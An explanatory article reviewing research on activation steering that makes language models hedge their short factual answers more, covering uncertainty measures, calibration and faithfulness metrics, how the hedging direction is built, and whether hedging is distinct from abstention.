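# Steering a language model's hedging at inference time to reduce hallucinations in short factual answers

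## What are hedging, hallucination and steering?

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Many people use them to look up facts. When a model lacks a fact, it often gives a wrong answer in the same confident wording as its right ones, which researchers call a hallucination. One remedy is to shift the numbers the model computes while answering, without retraining it, in a direction that makes its wording more doubtful. The aim is to make wrong answers sound unsure while leaving right answers mostly unchanged.

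*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the central study of this remedy, gives the example of asking a model for the 29th largest city in England. The model might answer "Bournemouth", "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", or "I don't know". The unhedged tone of "Bournemouth" suggests that the reader doesn't need to check it. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" gives the same city with a warning, so a reader who needs the right answer will look it up, and one who is merely curious still has a lead. "I don't know" protects the reader from a false belief, but it also withholds the right answer if the city is Bournemouth.

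The "Hmm, maybe" is a hedge, meaning wording that signals an answer may be wrong. "I don't know" is an abstention. Ji and colleagues call any attempted answer that does not match the reference answer a hallucination, and a confident hallucination if its wording also shows little doubt. Researchers disagree about whether a properly hedged error counts as a hallucination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would reserve the term for errors that are not properly hedged.

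### The questions

Nearly all the evidence on steered hedging comes from closed-book short-form question answering. "Closed-book" means the model answers from what it learned in training, without a search engine or documents to consult. "Short-form" means the answer is a name, a date or at most a sentence, which usually makes it easy to mark right or wrong. Ji and colleagues use another language model to mark the answers. It compares each one with a list of accepted answers and outputs yes or no.

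The questions come from three collections. TriviaQA includes 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts. NQ-Open derives from Natural Questions, a set of queries that real users typed, with answers in English Wikipedia. PopQA consists of about 14,000 questions generated from entries in the database Wikidata, many of them about people and works that few texts mention. Before any steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered 71.3% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, 50.7% of NQ-Open and 23.5% of PopQA. Much of the shortfall on PopQA came from the 42.8% of questions that the model declined to answer. The wrong answers, which a hedging method has to catch, made up 23.3% of responses on TriviaQA, 40.2% on NQ-Open and 33.7% on PopQA.

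### Doubt in the wording

Ji and colleagues define the verbal uncertainty of an answer as the doubt it leaves in a listener:

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

Here P is the claim ("Bournemouth is the 29th largest city in England"), U is the utterance, and C is the context, here just the question. If a listener who hears "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" would think the claim is 50% likely to be true, the verbal uncertainty is 0.5. If the same listener would be 95% sure after hearing only "Bournemouth", the verbal uncertainty is 0.05. Because this definition is based on the effect on a listener, it captures the uncertainty in answers like "either the first or the second episode", which counting hedge words such as "maybe" would miss.

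Polling listeners about thousands of answers is impractical, so a second language model judges the answers instead. This judge reads the question and the answer and returns a decisiveness score between 0 and 1, and verbal uncertainty is 1 minus that score. The judge's instructions include sample scores for a question about the television series *Criminal Minds*. An answer that opens with "I think" and names an episode gets 0.8. One that opens with "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" gets 0.6, and one that offers two possible episodes gets 0.5. Reasonable people could rank these answers differently. Ji and colleagues then average the scores over several answers to the same question.

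"I don't know" gets a decisiveness of 0, and so a verbal uncertainty of 1. This is more a convention than a consequence of the definition, since someone who declines to answer has made no claim P for a listener to doubt. The convention treats abstention as the strongest form of hedging. Whether abstention and hedging are related in this way inside a model is an empirical question.

Tests of how well such a judge scores hedging have given mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, whose approach Ji and colleagues follow, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) inserted known hedges into 100 answers and found that the judge's scores broadly agreed with the probabilities people attach to those phrases. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 300 PopQA answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 between human ratings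 and scores from the 2024 set-up. Their own best combination of judge and instructions reached 0.67. With a newer judge, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) got 0.88 on short answers in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. Ji and colleagues used yet another judge and cross-checked it by measuring how closely each answer resembled a set of typical expressions of doubt, so the 0.21 does not directly apply to their scores. Even so, a single verbal uncertainty score is best treated as a rough estimate. Averages over a thousand questions are more reliable, provided the judge's errors are not all in the same direction.

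### Doubt in the model

A model's uncertainty can also show up as variation in its answers. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and picks one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When asked the same question repeatedly at a fairly high temperature, the model tends to give the same answer if it has learned the fact well and different answers if it is guessing. This variation in meaning is called semantic uncertainty, and it is usually measured by semantic entropy.

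Ji and colleagues sample ten answers per question at a temperature of 1, plus one at 0.1 that serves as the model's main answer. Next they sort the ten into groups by meaning. Two answers share a group if each implies the other, so "Bournemouth" and "It's Bournemouth" count as the same answer. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the shares that fall into each group:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Imagine that the ten answers split into four for Bournemouth, three for Swindon, two for Norwich and one for Southend. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their contributions to the sum are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, which makes an entropy of 1.28. With ten samples the highest possible value is ln 10, about 2.30, which occurs when all ten answers differ in meaning. Dividing by ln 10 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1.28 becomes 0.56. Had nine answers said Bournemouth and one Swindon, the entropy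 would have been 0.33, or 0.14 after division. (Ji and colleagues describe their own rescaling as min-max normalisation, which gives the same numbers if the two extremes are 0 and ln 10.)

Semantic entropy is low when the model keeps giving the same answer, even if that answer is a mistake or a refusal. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model was asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding and kept replying that it had no information. All the replies landed in one group, so the semantic entropy was 0.00, the same as for a fact the model never gets wrong. Semantic entropy can also be too high. If the sampled answers agree on the core fact but add different details, they can land in separate groups and make a correct answer look uncertain.

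Semantic and verbal uncertainty, both on a scale from 0 to 1, are only loosely related across questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between them was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. Consistent refusals probably explain part of the PopQA figure, because they combine the highest verbal uncertainty with the lowest semantic entropy and made up 31% of the responses there. On TriviaQA, Ji and colleagues found a large group of wrong answers with the opposite pattern, high semantic entropy and low verbal uncertainty. In these cases the model gives different answers when asked again but sounds sure each time. Ji and colleagues want the model to hedge these answers.

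### Changing the wording from inside

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) and passes the list through a stack of layers (32 in the same model). Each layer computes an update from that list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the list. This running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are that layer's activations. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's list to compute the probability of every possible next token.

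A list of 4,096 numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A good deal of research suggests that models represent many properties of text as directions in this space. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings of this kind for sentiment, for the language of a text, and for whether a model refuses a request. If expressed doubt has a direction as well, then pushing the activations along it should make the model write more doubtfully, although nobody has touched the question or the weights. This is activation steering, and the operation itself is a single addition:

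h ← h + α·r

The vector h holds the activations at some layer, r is the steering vector, and the steering strength α sets how far to move h along r. In an example with three dimensions instead of 4,096, if h is (2, −1, 0.5), r is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α is 2, the new activations h + αr are (3.2, −1, 2.1), which the later layers then use. A positive α moves the activations towards r, and a negative α moves them away from it. Here, r is the hedging direction, which Ji and colleagues call the Verbal Uncertainty Feature. They obtain it by comparing average activations on questions that draw heavily hedged answers with those on questions that draw unhedged ones.

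An operator can turn steering on or off for each question, or vary α between questions, and needs to store only one vector per layer. Steering requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on models they can reach only through a company's interface. It also doesn't add knowledge. If Bournemouth is the wrong city, a hedged "Bournemouth" is still wrong, but the reader has a better chance of noticing the error.

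### Calibration and faithfulness

A model's hedging can be judged by its calibration or its faithfulness, which are easily confused. Calibration is how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Faithfulness is how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence, regardless of whether its answers are correct. A model that names the same wrong city ten times out of ten, without hedging, is perfectly faithful, but those answers worsen its calibration. A model that adds "I'm about 60% sure" to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but you can't tell from its hedges which answers it would change if asked again.

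The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.55, of which 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, where 0 would be perfect calibration.

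The Brier score is the squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, averaged over all answers, where a correct outcome counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at confidence 0.9 and 0.36 at confidence 0.6, while a right answer at 0.9 scores 0.01. The model in the example scores 0.25. If it had stated its overall accuracy of 0.62 as its confidence every time, its ECE would have dropped to zero, but its Brier score would have improved only to 0.24. Both measures depend on which confidence is used. In MetaFaith, for instance, Liu and colleagues compute both from the model's internal confidence, so the results reflect the model's consistency, not its wording.

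For faithfulness, Yona and colleagues in 2024 proposed a score for each claim in an answer:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Internal confidence here is the share of resampled answers that do not contradict the claim. It is 0.4 in the example where four of the ten answers were "Bournemouth". Answering "Bournemouth" without a hedge has decisiveness 1 and scores 0.4 for faithfulness, while a hedge that leaves the listener 50% confident in the claim scores 0.9.

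A model that never hedges can get a high plain average of these scores if it is internally confident about most of the questions in a test. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this by grouping answers into ten bins by internal confidence, averaging faithfulness within each bin, and weighting the bins equally. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its internal confidence, which averages about 0.5 across the equally weighted bins. Hedging at random also scores 0.5. Only higher scores suggest that a model's hedging tracks its internal confidence.

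cMFG scores have stayed near the bottom of the useful range. In MetaFaith's survey of 16 models on ten datasets, average cMFG ran from 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt didn't ask for hedging, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions for each dataset. An average of 0.36 is oddly low for models whose main fault is that they never hedge. Sparse bins may be part of the reason. According to Gani and colleagues, cMFG becomes unstable when a model's confidence stays in a narrow range, leaving many bins nearly empty. A revised version, cMFG*, covers only the range of confidence that a model uses. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports cMFG* scores of 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with prompts designed to bring out faithful hedging.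 Gani and colleagues find averages between 0.66 and 0.78 for two models that reason at length before answering, though a model's score can change by up to 0.12 depending on how its internal confidence is estimated. Comparing these scores with the older ones requires caution, because the baseline of 0.5 assumes confidence spread over the whole scale, and a model that is always fairly confident can score well above it on cMFG* without hedging.

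All of these faithfulness scores are based on how a human reader would interpret hedges. A model might instead use "perhaps" in its own consistent way, and Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this in 13 models on 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they computed the model's average internal confidence when using it on one dataset, then measured how far off that average was on new questions. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. Models mostly ranked their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences. A reader who learns how confident a model is when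 it says "probably" on one subject therefore cannot assume the same confidence on another.

### How models hedge when nobody asks

Most of these studies prompt the model to express doubt. Ordinary users rarely do, so what models write unprompted is more relevant to them. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this unprompted wording at the end of May 2026 on five models with downloadable weights: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any response. Each of 142 factual questions appeared in two forms, one complete and one missing its main referent. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention uncertainty.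 Two raters each scored about half of the 5,620 responses in the wider study, with only 600 scored by both. They marked each answer as right, wrong or abstained, and its wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely").

The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions and guessed on the rest. Among attempted answers, 39.1% were wrong on complete questions and 52.0% on incomplete ones. Of all the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Pooling both forms of question did not inflate that figure, since the unhedged share on complete questions alone was slightly higher, at 77.7%. The rubric matters more, because it counts answers with "likely" as qualified rather than hedged, so some of the "unhedged" errors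 contained a mild warning. The raters also agreed poorly on wording at first and reached full agreement only after rereading the definitions and scoring that column again.

The models hedged more when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers against 11.1% of right ones. To measure how much this helps a reader, Sadi and colleagues use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that doubt separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' unprompted wording scored only 0.56 because, at these hedging rates, about 70% of such pairs have a hedge in both answers or in neither, so the wording doesn't help the reader tell which answer is wrong.

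Internal signals do considerably better. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues collect published AUROC values for confidence measures and find that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, with semantic entropy averaging 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. This average isn't directly comparable with the 0.56 from Sadi and colleagues, who used different models and questions, but the gap suggests that models carry usable information about their likely errors that their wording leaves out. Steering tries to put some of that information into the answer. Even wording that followed semantic entropy exactly would leave some wrong answers sounding sure and some right ones sounding doubtful, because an AUROC of 0.79 means that about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer is ranked in the wrong order.

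## How is the hedging direction found and tested?

Ji and colleagues find the hedging direction r using difference in means. They subtract a model's average activations on questions it answers without hedging from its average activations on questions it answers with heavy hedging. This needs no training, but the result depends heavily on which questions go into the two groups.

### From scored answers to a vector

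Models seldom hedge unprompted, so the prompt includes an instruction that, if uncertain, the model should "convey this uncertainty verbally by precisely hedging this answer". The prompt also limits the answer to one sentence. The model answers each question several times, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scores the answers for verbal uncertainty. The scores are then averaged for each question.

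For the vectors in their main experiments, Ji and colleagues then put questions that score at least 0.9 in the uncertain set and questions that score at most 0.05 in the certain set, and discard the rest. The upper cut-off is strict, because even "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scores only 0.4 on the judge's scale, against 1 for "I don't know". If every answer scored either 0.4 or 1, at least five in six would have to be "I don't know" for the average to reach 0.9. The uncertain set therefore probably consists mostly of questions that the model declined to answer, and the vector runs from flat assertion towards abstention, with "maybe" somewhere in between.

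Next, the model reads each question in the two sets, and Ji and colleagues record the activations of the question's last token at every layer. At that point the model has processed the whole question but has written none of the answer. For each layer l, they compute

d⁽ˡ⁾ = (mean of h⁽ˡ⁾ over uncertain questions) − (mean of h⁽ˡ⁾ over certain questions)

r⁽ˡ⁾ = d⁽ˡ⁾ / ‖d⁽ˡ⁾‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by it gives r a length of 1, so that the steering strength α alone sets the size of each push.

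In a two-dimensional example with two questions in each set, the uncertain questions have activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2), and the certain ones have (1, −1) and (3, −3), which average (2, −2). The difference d is (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5r to the certain average gives the uncertain average.

### Separation, similarity and steering

Ji and colleagues applied this procedure to the instruction-tuned versions of three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on all three question collections. To check whether the two sets of questions produce different activations, they first projected the activations onto two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. From the middle layers on, the uncertain and certain questions formed two clusters that a straight line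 could separate. This is a fairly weak test, because sets drawn from opposite ends of a scale should be easy to separate, and the plot can't show what separates them.

A second check compares the vectors from the three collections using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Unrelated directions in a space this large almost always have a similarity near 0. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) measured about 0 ± 0.02 between random vectors and its own steering vectors in a 2,560-dimensional model. The vectors from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA were highly similar in the middle and later layers of all three models. They therefore share something that doesn't depend on the quirks of one collection, such as PopQA's machine-generated phrasing.

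Neither check shows that the vector affects what the model writes. To test this, Ji and colleagues added α·r to the activations of all tokens and had the judge score the new answers. Average verbal uncertainty rose with positive α and fell with negative α, and larger values of either sign had larger effects. This held for every model and collection they tried. In one example, a model was asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East. It first answered "the Harlem River" with no hedge. At α = 0.14 and α = 0.70, it said it was uncertain about the third river, then named the Harlem. At α = 1.4, it said it could not verify the name.

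The method steers every layer from about the middle of the model to the end, each with its own vector. These are layers 15 to 31 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, and 16 to 27 in Qwen2.5. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a vector added at layer 15 persists through the later layers unless something cancels it, and in Llama and Mistral sixteen more vectors are added after it. If the vectors of neighbouring layers point in similar directions, an α of 1 moves the final activations by far more than one unit. The same α would be a much smaller intervention in a method that steers only one layer.

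Steering tests by Ji and colleagues support the claim that one vector per layer is enough to raise or lower hedging. Other directions might also do this, so the claim is more modest than their description of verbal uncertainty as a feature "mediated by a single direction".

The researchers compared the hedging direction with random vectors of the same strength, because any large enough disturbance might also change a model's wording. They used Llama-3.1-8B with their full method, which steers only the answers it flags as likely hallucinations and sets α separately for each question. They also built a direction from TriviaQA alone and tested it on the other two collections.

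| | No steering | Random vectors | Direction from TriviaQA only | Direction from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verbal uncertainty of incorrect responses** | | | | |
| TriviaQA | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.55 |
| NQ-Open | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| PopQA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| **Confident hallucinations (% of questions)** | | | | |
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | – | 19.0 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
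| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 21.6 |

The upper half of the table is good evidence that the direction affects hedging. Random vectors barely changed the wording of incorrect responses, while the hedging direction made them clearly more hedged on NQ-Open and PopQA. The direction built from TriviaQA alone did almost as well on questions from outside TriviaQA as the direction built from all three collections.

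Random vectors also cut confident hallucinations, by 3 to 5 percentage points, and Ji and colleagues don't explain why. On TriviaQA, this reduction is about three quarters as large as the hedging direction's. The difference there is 1.1 points, or 11 answers in a test of 1,000 questions, and it could be noise because there is no measure of how much results vary from one random vector to the next. The hedging direction's leads on NQ-Open and PopQA, 9.0 and 7.2 points, are much harder to attribute to chance.

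An experiment in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) suggests that comparing a direction with only one random vector gives weak evidence when the effect is small. It compared a direction for ambiguity in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 20 random ones. The ambiguity direction beat most of them in some settings, but not consistently across datasets and ways of asking for confidence. The experiment measured calibration, which steering of any kind changed little, so the result doesn't contradict the clear effect on wording in Llama-3.1-8B.

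### Why Qwen needs a larger α

Qwen2.5 responded much less than Llama or Mistral to the same α, which Ji and colleagues attribute to its larger activations. Larger activations put the uncertain and certain averages farther apart, but dividing d by its length to get r removes that distance. In the two-dimensional example, the averages are 5 apart, so an α of 1 covers a fifth of the gap. If every activation were ten times as large, r would still be (0.6, 0.8), but the averages would be 50 apart and the same α would cover only a fiftieth. In their later experiments, Ji and colleagues cap α at 0.4 in Mistral, 1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3 in Qwen2.5.

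Newer models from the same families show a similar difference in scale. Itai and colleagues found that the difference vectors, before normalisation, had lengths of up to about 100 in Qwen3-4B but only around 10 in Llama-3.2-3B.

Scale may not be the whole explanation. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steer the confidence that a model states as a number from 0 to 100. They scale each steering vector to the average length of the activations at its layer, so an α of 0.5 is half the length of a typical activation in any model. When they applied a vector built from maths problems to TriviaQA questions, raising α from −0.75 to 0.75 increased the average confidence of Llama-3.1-8B from 6% to 77%, but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 53% to 64%. Miao and Ungar point out that Qwen starts out more confident, which leaves less room to raise its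 confidence, but that doesn't explain why steering in the other direction lowered it so little. On the maths problems, Qwen's confidence ranged from 29% to 93%, so the vector worked there but had much less effect on TriviaQA. Ji and colleagues steered confidence expressed in words, and used instruction-tuned models rather than the base models in this experiment, so their Qwen result may have a different cause.

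### One judge on both sides

In the main experiments, the same judge picks the questions that define the direction and scores the steered answers. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this could be circular. For example, if the judge gave higher uncertainty scores to longer answers regardless of content, the "uncertain" set would contain questions with long answers. The resulting vector would then make answers longer, and the judge would score them as more uncertain. Steering would appear to work even though the model expressed no more doubt than before.

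To check whether the direction depended on the judge, Ji and colleagues rebuilt it with scores from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In the middle and later layers, the new vectors closely matched the original. They also built directions without a judge, since language models might share a bias. They wrote two lists of about fifty phrases each, one for personal doubt ("I simply don't know") and one for questions that nobody can answer ("Nobody knows"). They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that reflects its meaning, to score each answer's uncertainty by how closely it resembled the phrases. The resulting directions also closely matched the original. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA with the direction based on personal doubt, the judge's scores rose and fell with α as before.

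To check the judge's scores, four of the paper's authors rated the decisiveness of 50 TriviaQA answers by Llama-3.1-70B on a five-point scale. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the judge's scores was 0.80, slightly above the 0.73 among the raters. The answers were unsteered, so this result supports the labels in the first step more than the scores in the last step.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) adds some support, using a different model and a different rater. It identifies internal features of Qwen3-4B that go with expressed uncertainty in a set of controlled stories. On a separate task with 70 probable and 70 improbable items, it fixes the top 20 features at one to five times their values in the stories, and Claude Haiku rates how certain the outputs sound. More outputs sounded uncertain in both groups. The increase was small on probable items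 and didn't grow at higher multiples, but on improbable items it kept growing. Setting twenty features together isn't the same as adding one vector, so this supports a hedging direction less directly than the paper suggests. But it does make it less likely that steerable doubt is an artefact of one judge, and it hints that the same intervention produces more hedging where there is more reason for doubt.

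Together, the replies mostly resolve the circularity objection. An answer-length bias, for instance, could explain the results only if it affected three language models and also the similarity to a list of phrases. However, the checks can't distinguish doubt from refusal. The phrase lists include "No idea, sorry" and "I'd rather not speculate", so the embedding method, like the judges, would classify questions that the model declined to answer as uncertain.

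### Different questions in the two sets

All of these checks change how the answers are scored, not the pool of questions. If the scoring methods agree, the uncertain set contains much the same questions each time, and those questions differ from the certain ones in more than the wording of their answers. For example, a model that states the capital of France flatly may well decline to name the occupation of a little-known politician. The second question is harder, covers a different topic, and has a subject that appears in far fewer texts. Subtracting the two sets' averages keeps all of these differences.

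In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first coordinate measures how obscure a question's subject is and the second measures how much doubt the answer will express. Each unit of α along the vector (0.6, 0.8) then adds 0.6 of obscurity as well as 0.8 of doubt. Comparing questions of equal obscurity would have given a difference of (0, 4) and so the unit vector (0, 1), which adds only doubt.

Steering tests don't rule out that part of the vector encodes obscurity. If it does, adding the vector gives the later layers activations typical of an obscure subject, and the model hedges as it usually does on such subjects. The judge records more doubt in either case. This matters because the method is supposed to change the wording but not the answer. A vector that makes the model treat a familiar subject as unfamiliar might also stop it from giving the right answer.

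At least one part of such a mixture, difficulty, can be read from the activations. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe's readings still correlate with a problem's difficulty after controlling for its length and topic. In two of the models tested, the model's uncertainty about its next token added almost nothing to the probe. Uncertain questions are very probably harder on average, so a difference in means would pick up some of this signal. The similarity between collections does not rule this out, because hard questions and obscure subjects occur in all three.

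Miao and Ungar avoid the problem by comparing a model's activations across different prompts for the same question. They ask the model how confident it is that it could solve a problem, without solving it, and repeat this with 11 versions of the prompt. One version tells the model that it is "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities, another encourages it to trust its reasoning, and one adds no note. For each question, they take the average activations for the versions that drew a confidence above 75% and subtract the average for the versions that drew a confidence below 25%. They then average these differences over all questions that had both kinds of response. Difficulty, topic and obscurity cancel out because both averages come from the same question.

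The resulting vector could strongly raise or lower stated confidence, as the figures for Llama show. Steering expressed confidence therefore doesn't require a contrast between hard and easy questions. This is the best available evidence that Ji and colleagues could have found a similar effect without that confound. However, it concerns confidence stated as numbers rather than hedging in words, and nobody has shown that the two vectors point the same way.

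The framing of the prompt is a confound in this design. Miao and Ungar write that the design also controls for framing, but the low-confidence side will consist mainly of prompts that urge caution, and the high-confidence side of prompts that encourage the model or add nothing. They take the activations from the end of the prompt, after any added caution or encouragement. Part of the vector may therefore encode the prompt's request for caution rather than the doubt a model would express unasked.

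Their probes are also relevant to the difficulty question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction that best predicts how often the model answers correctly is almost at right angles to the one that best predicts its stated confidence, with a cosine below 0.04. A vector could therefore, in principle, change expressed confidence without changing the model's signal for difficulty. But those probes used separate prompts for answering and for rating confidence. When one prompt asked for both, the difference-in-means directions for confidence and accuracy were strongly opposed, with a cosine of −0.63 at one layer. Ji and colleagues ask for the answer and the hedge together, so their set-up is closer to the second case, where doubt and difficulty are harder to separate.

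Itai and colleagues, who study when models abstain, instead build pairs of questions from a shared template. To represent missing knowledge, they replace a real name with an invented one, so "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" To represent ambiguity, they might delete the year from a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*, a title several films share. They compute each direction from 64 such pairs and, for comparison, another from questions drawn independently from existing datasets.

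A shared template keeps the phrasing, length and type of question nearly constant, so these can't explain the direction. The template doesn't control for obscurity in the knowledge pairs, where the name changes from famous to non-existent, about as large a difference in familiarity as possible. Ambiguity pairs that only delete a qualifier are much better controlled because they keep the same subject, but they concern questions with several right answers, not facts that the model lacks.

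In Qwen3-4B, the directions from matched pairs changed abstention more than those from independent datasets at the same strength. The two-dimensional example suggests why. A step of length 1 along (0.6, 0.8) moves only 0.8 along the doubt axis, while the same step along (0, 1) moves the full 1. The comparison somewhat favours the matched pairs, because Itai and colleagues tested every direction on new matched pairs built the same way. It also probably overstates the problem for Ji and colleagues, who draw both sets from the same collections and so avoid the largest style differences between datasets.

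The cleanest contrast would compare hedged and unhedged answers to the same question under the same prompt. Researchers would have to take the activations during the answer, for example just before the model writes "Bournemouth" in one sample and "maybe Bournemouth" in another. At the last token of the question, the activations are identical every time the model reads the same prompt, so the difference would be zero. Ji and colleagues, Miao and Ungar, and Itai and colleagues all build their vectors from activations at the end of the question or prompt, so it is still unclear how much of the hedging direction represents hedging itself.

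## Does the model separate hedging from declining to answer?

On the evidence so far, the model only partly separates hedging from declining to answer. The distinction matters because a hedged response should still give an answer, but Ji and colleagues' hedging direction probably comes mostly from questions that the model declined to answer.

Suppose a model computes a single confidence value between 0 and 1, hedges when it is below 0.8 and abstains when it is below 0.4. Steering that lowers the value by 0.3 turns an unhedged answer at 0.9 into a hedged one at 0.6, as intended. But it also lowers an already hedged answer from 0.6 to 0.3, so the model abstains. If separate mechanisms controlled hedging and abstention, a vector for hedging alone could keep that answer. Abstentions do rise under Ji and colleagues' full method, so this is a practical concern.

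### From "might" to "I don't know"

The most direct evidence comes from *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that produce words like "might", then checked whether the same parts produce "I don't know". They used 450 short logic stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out two boxes, the model should say that the pencil "is" in the third. If it rules out only one, the model should say "might".

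The model was given each story with three prompts. One asked it to complete a sentence beginning "The pencil", one told it to answer "I don't know" if the story didn't settle the question, and one asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5. On stories that left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the completed sentences, 27% of the answers to the "I don't know" prompt, and 80% of the confidence scores.

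Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for what produces the doubt using transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce the computation of part of a layer. A transcoder does this with a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Features often respond to something recognisable, so researchers can give them labels, such as "variations of could" for some of the features here. The researchers ranked features in layers 20 to 29 by how much their activity differed between open and settled stories, and by how strongly they pushed the next word towards "might" or "could" and away from "is" or "did".

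They conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small set of features overrides it. On open stories that the model had answered correctly, they scaled the top 20 uncertainty features down to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their normal activity. The share of answers that still expressed doubt fell to 69%, 39%, 16% and 0%, compared with 99% when they scaled down random features. Switching off the top 20 certainty features had no effect on settled stories, because many features shared by both kinds of story support the word "is". Overconfident errors looked like failures of the override, since only 44% of the wider set of 2,302 uncertainty features were active in them.

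Boosting the 20 features had the opposite effect. At 2.5 times their normal activity or more, 32 of 34 overconfident sentences became properly hedged. At three times, 30 of 82 wrongly committed answers became "I don't know", even though abstention had played no part in choosing the features. The same boost improved accuracy on open stories from 44% to 57% in Italian and from 64% to 71% in Chinese, so the features do more than promote the English word "might". But it brought only 1 of 241 overconfident numeric scores below 5, which may be because the model gave "5" such a high probability in these cases, 0.95 on average.

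Some of what produces "might" therefore also produces "I don't know". The experiment can't show which of the two a boosted model would write if it could write either one equally easily. A sentence that already begins "The pencil" leaves little room for "I don't know". With the abstention prompt, any answer without "I don't know" counted as certain, so some of the 52 answers that didn't flip may have gained an uncounted "might". The researchers also boosted only answers they knew to be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers the same boost would turn into abstentions.

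This evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task. The logic stories contain everything the model needs, and doubt follows from the premises. In closed-book question answering, doubt has to come from a failure to recall a fact, which could involve different features.

### Directions for abstention

Itai and colleagues started from abstention instead, using questions closer to trivia. They added their directions for ambiguity and for missing knowledge to Qwen3-4B, one layer at a time, and tested each on 128 new pairs of questions. A judge model labeled whether each response was an abstention.

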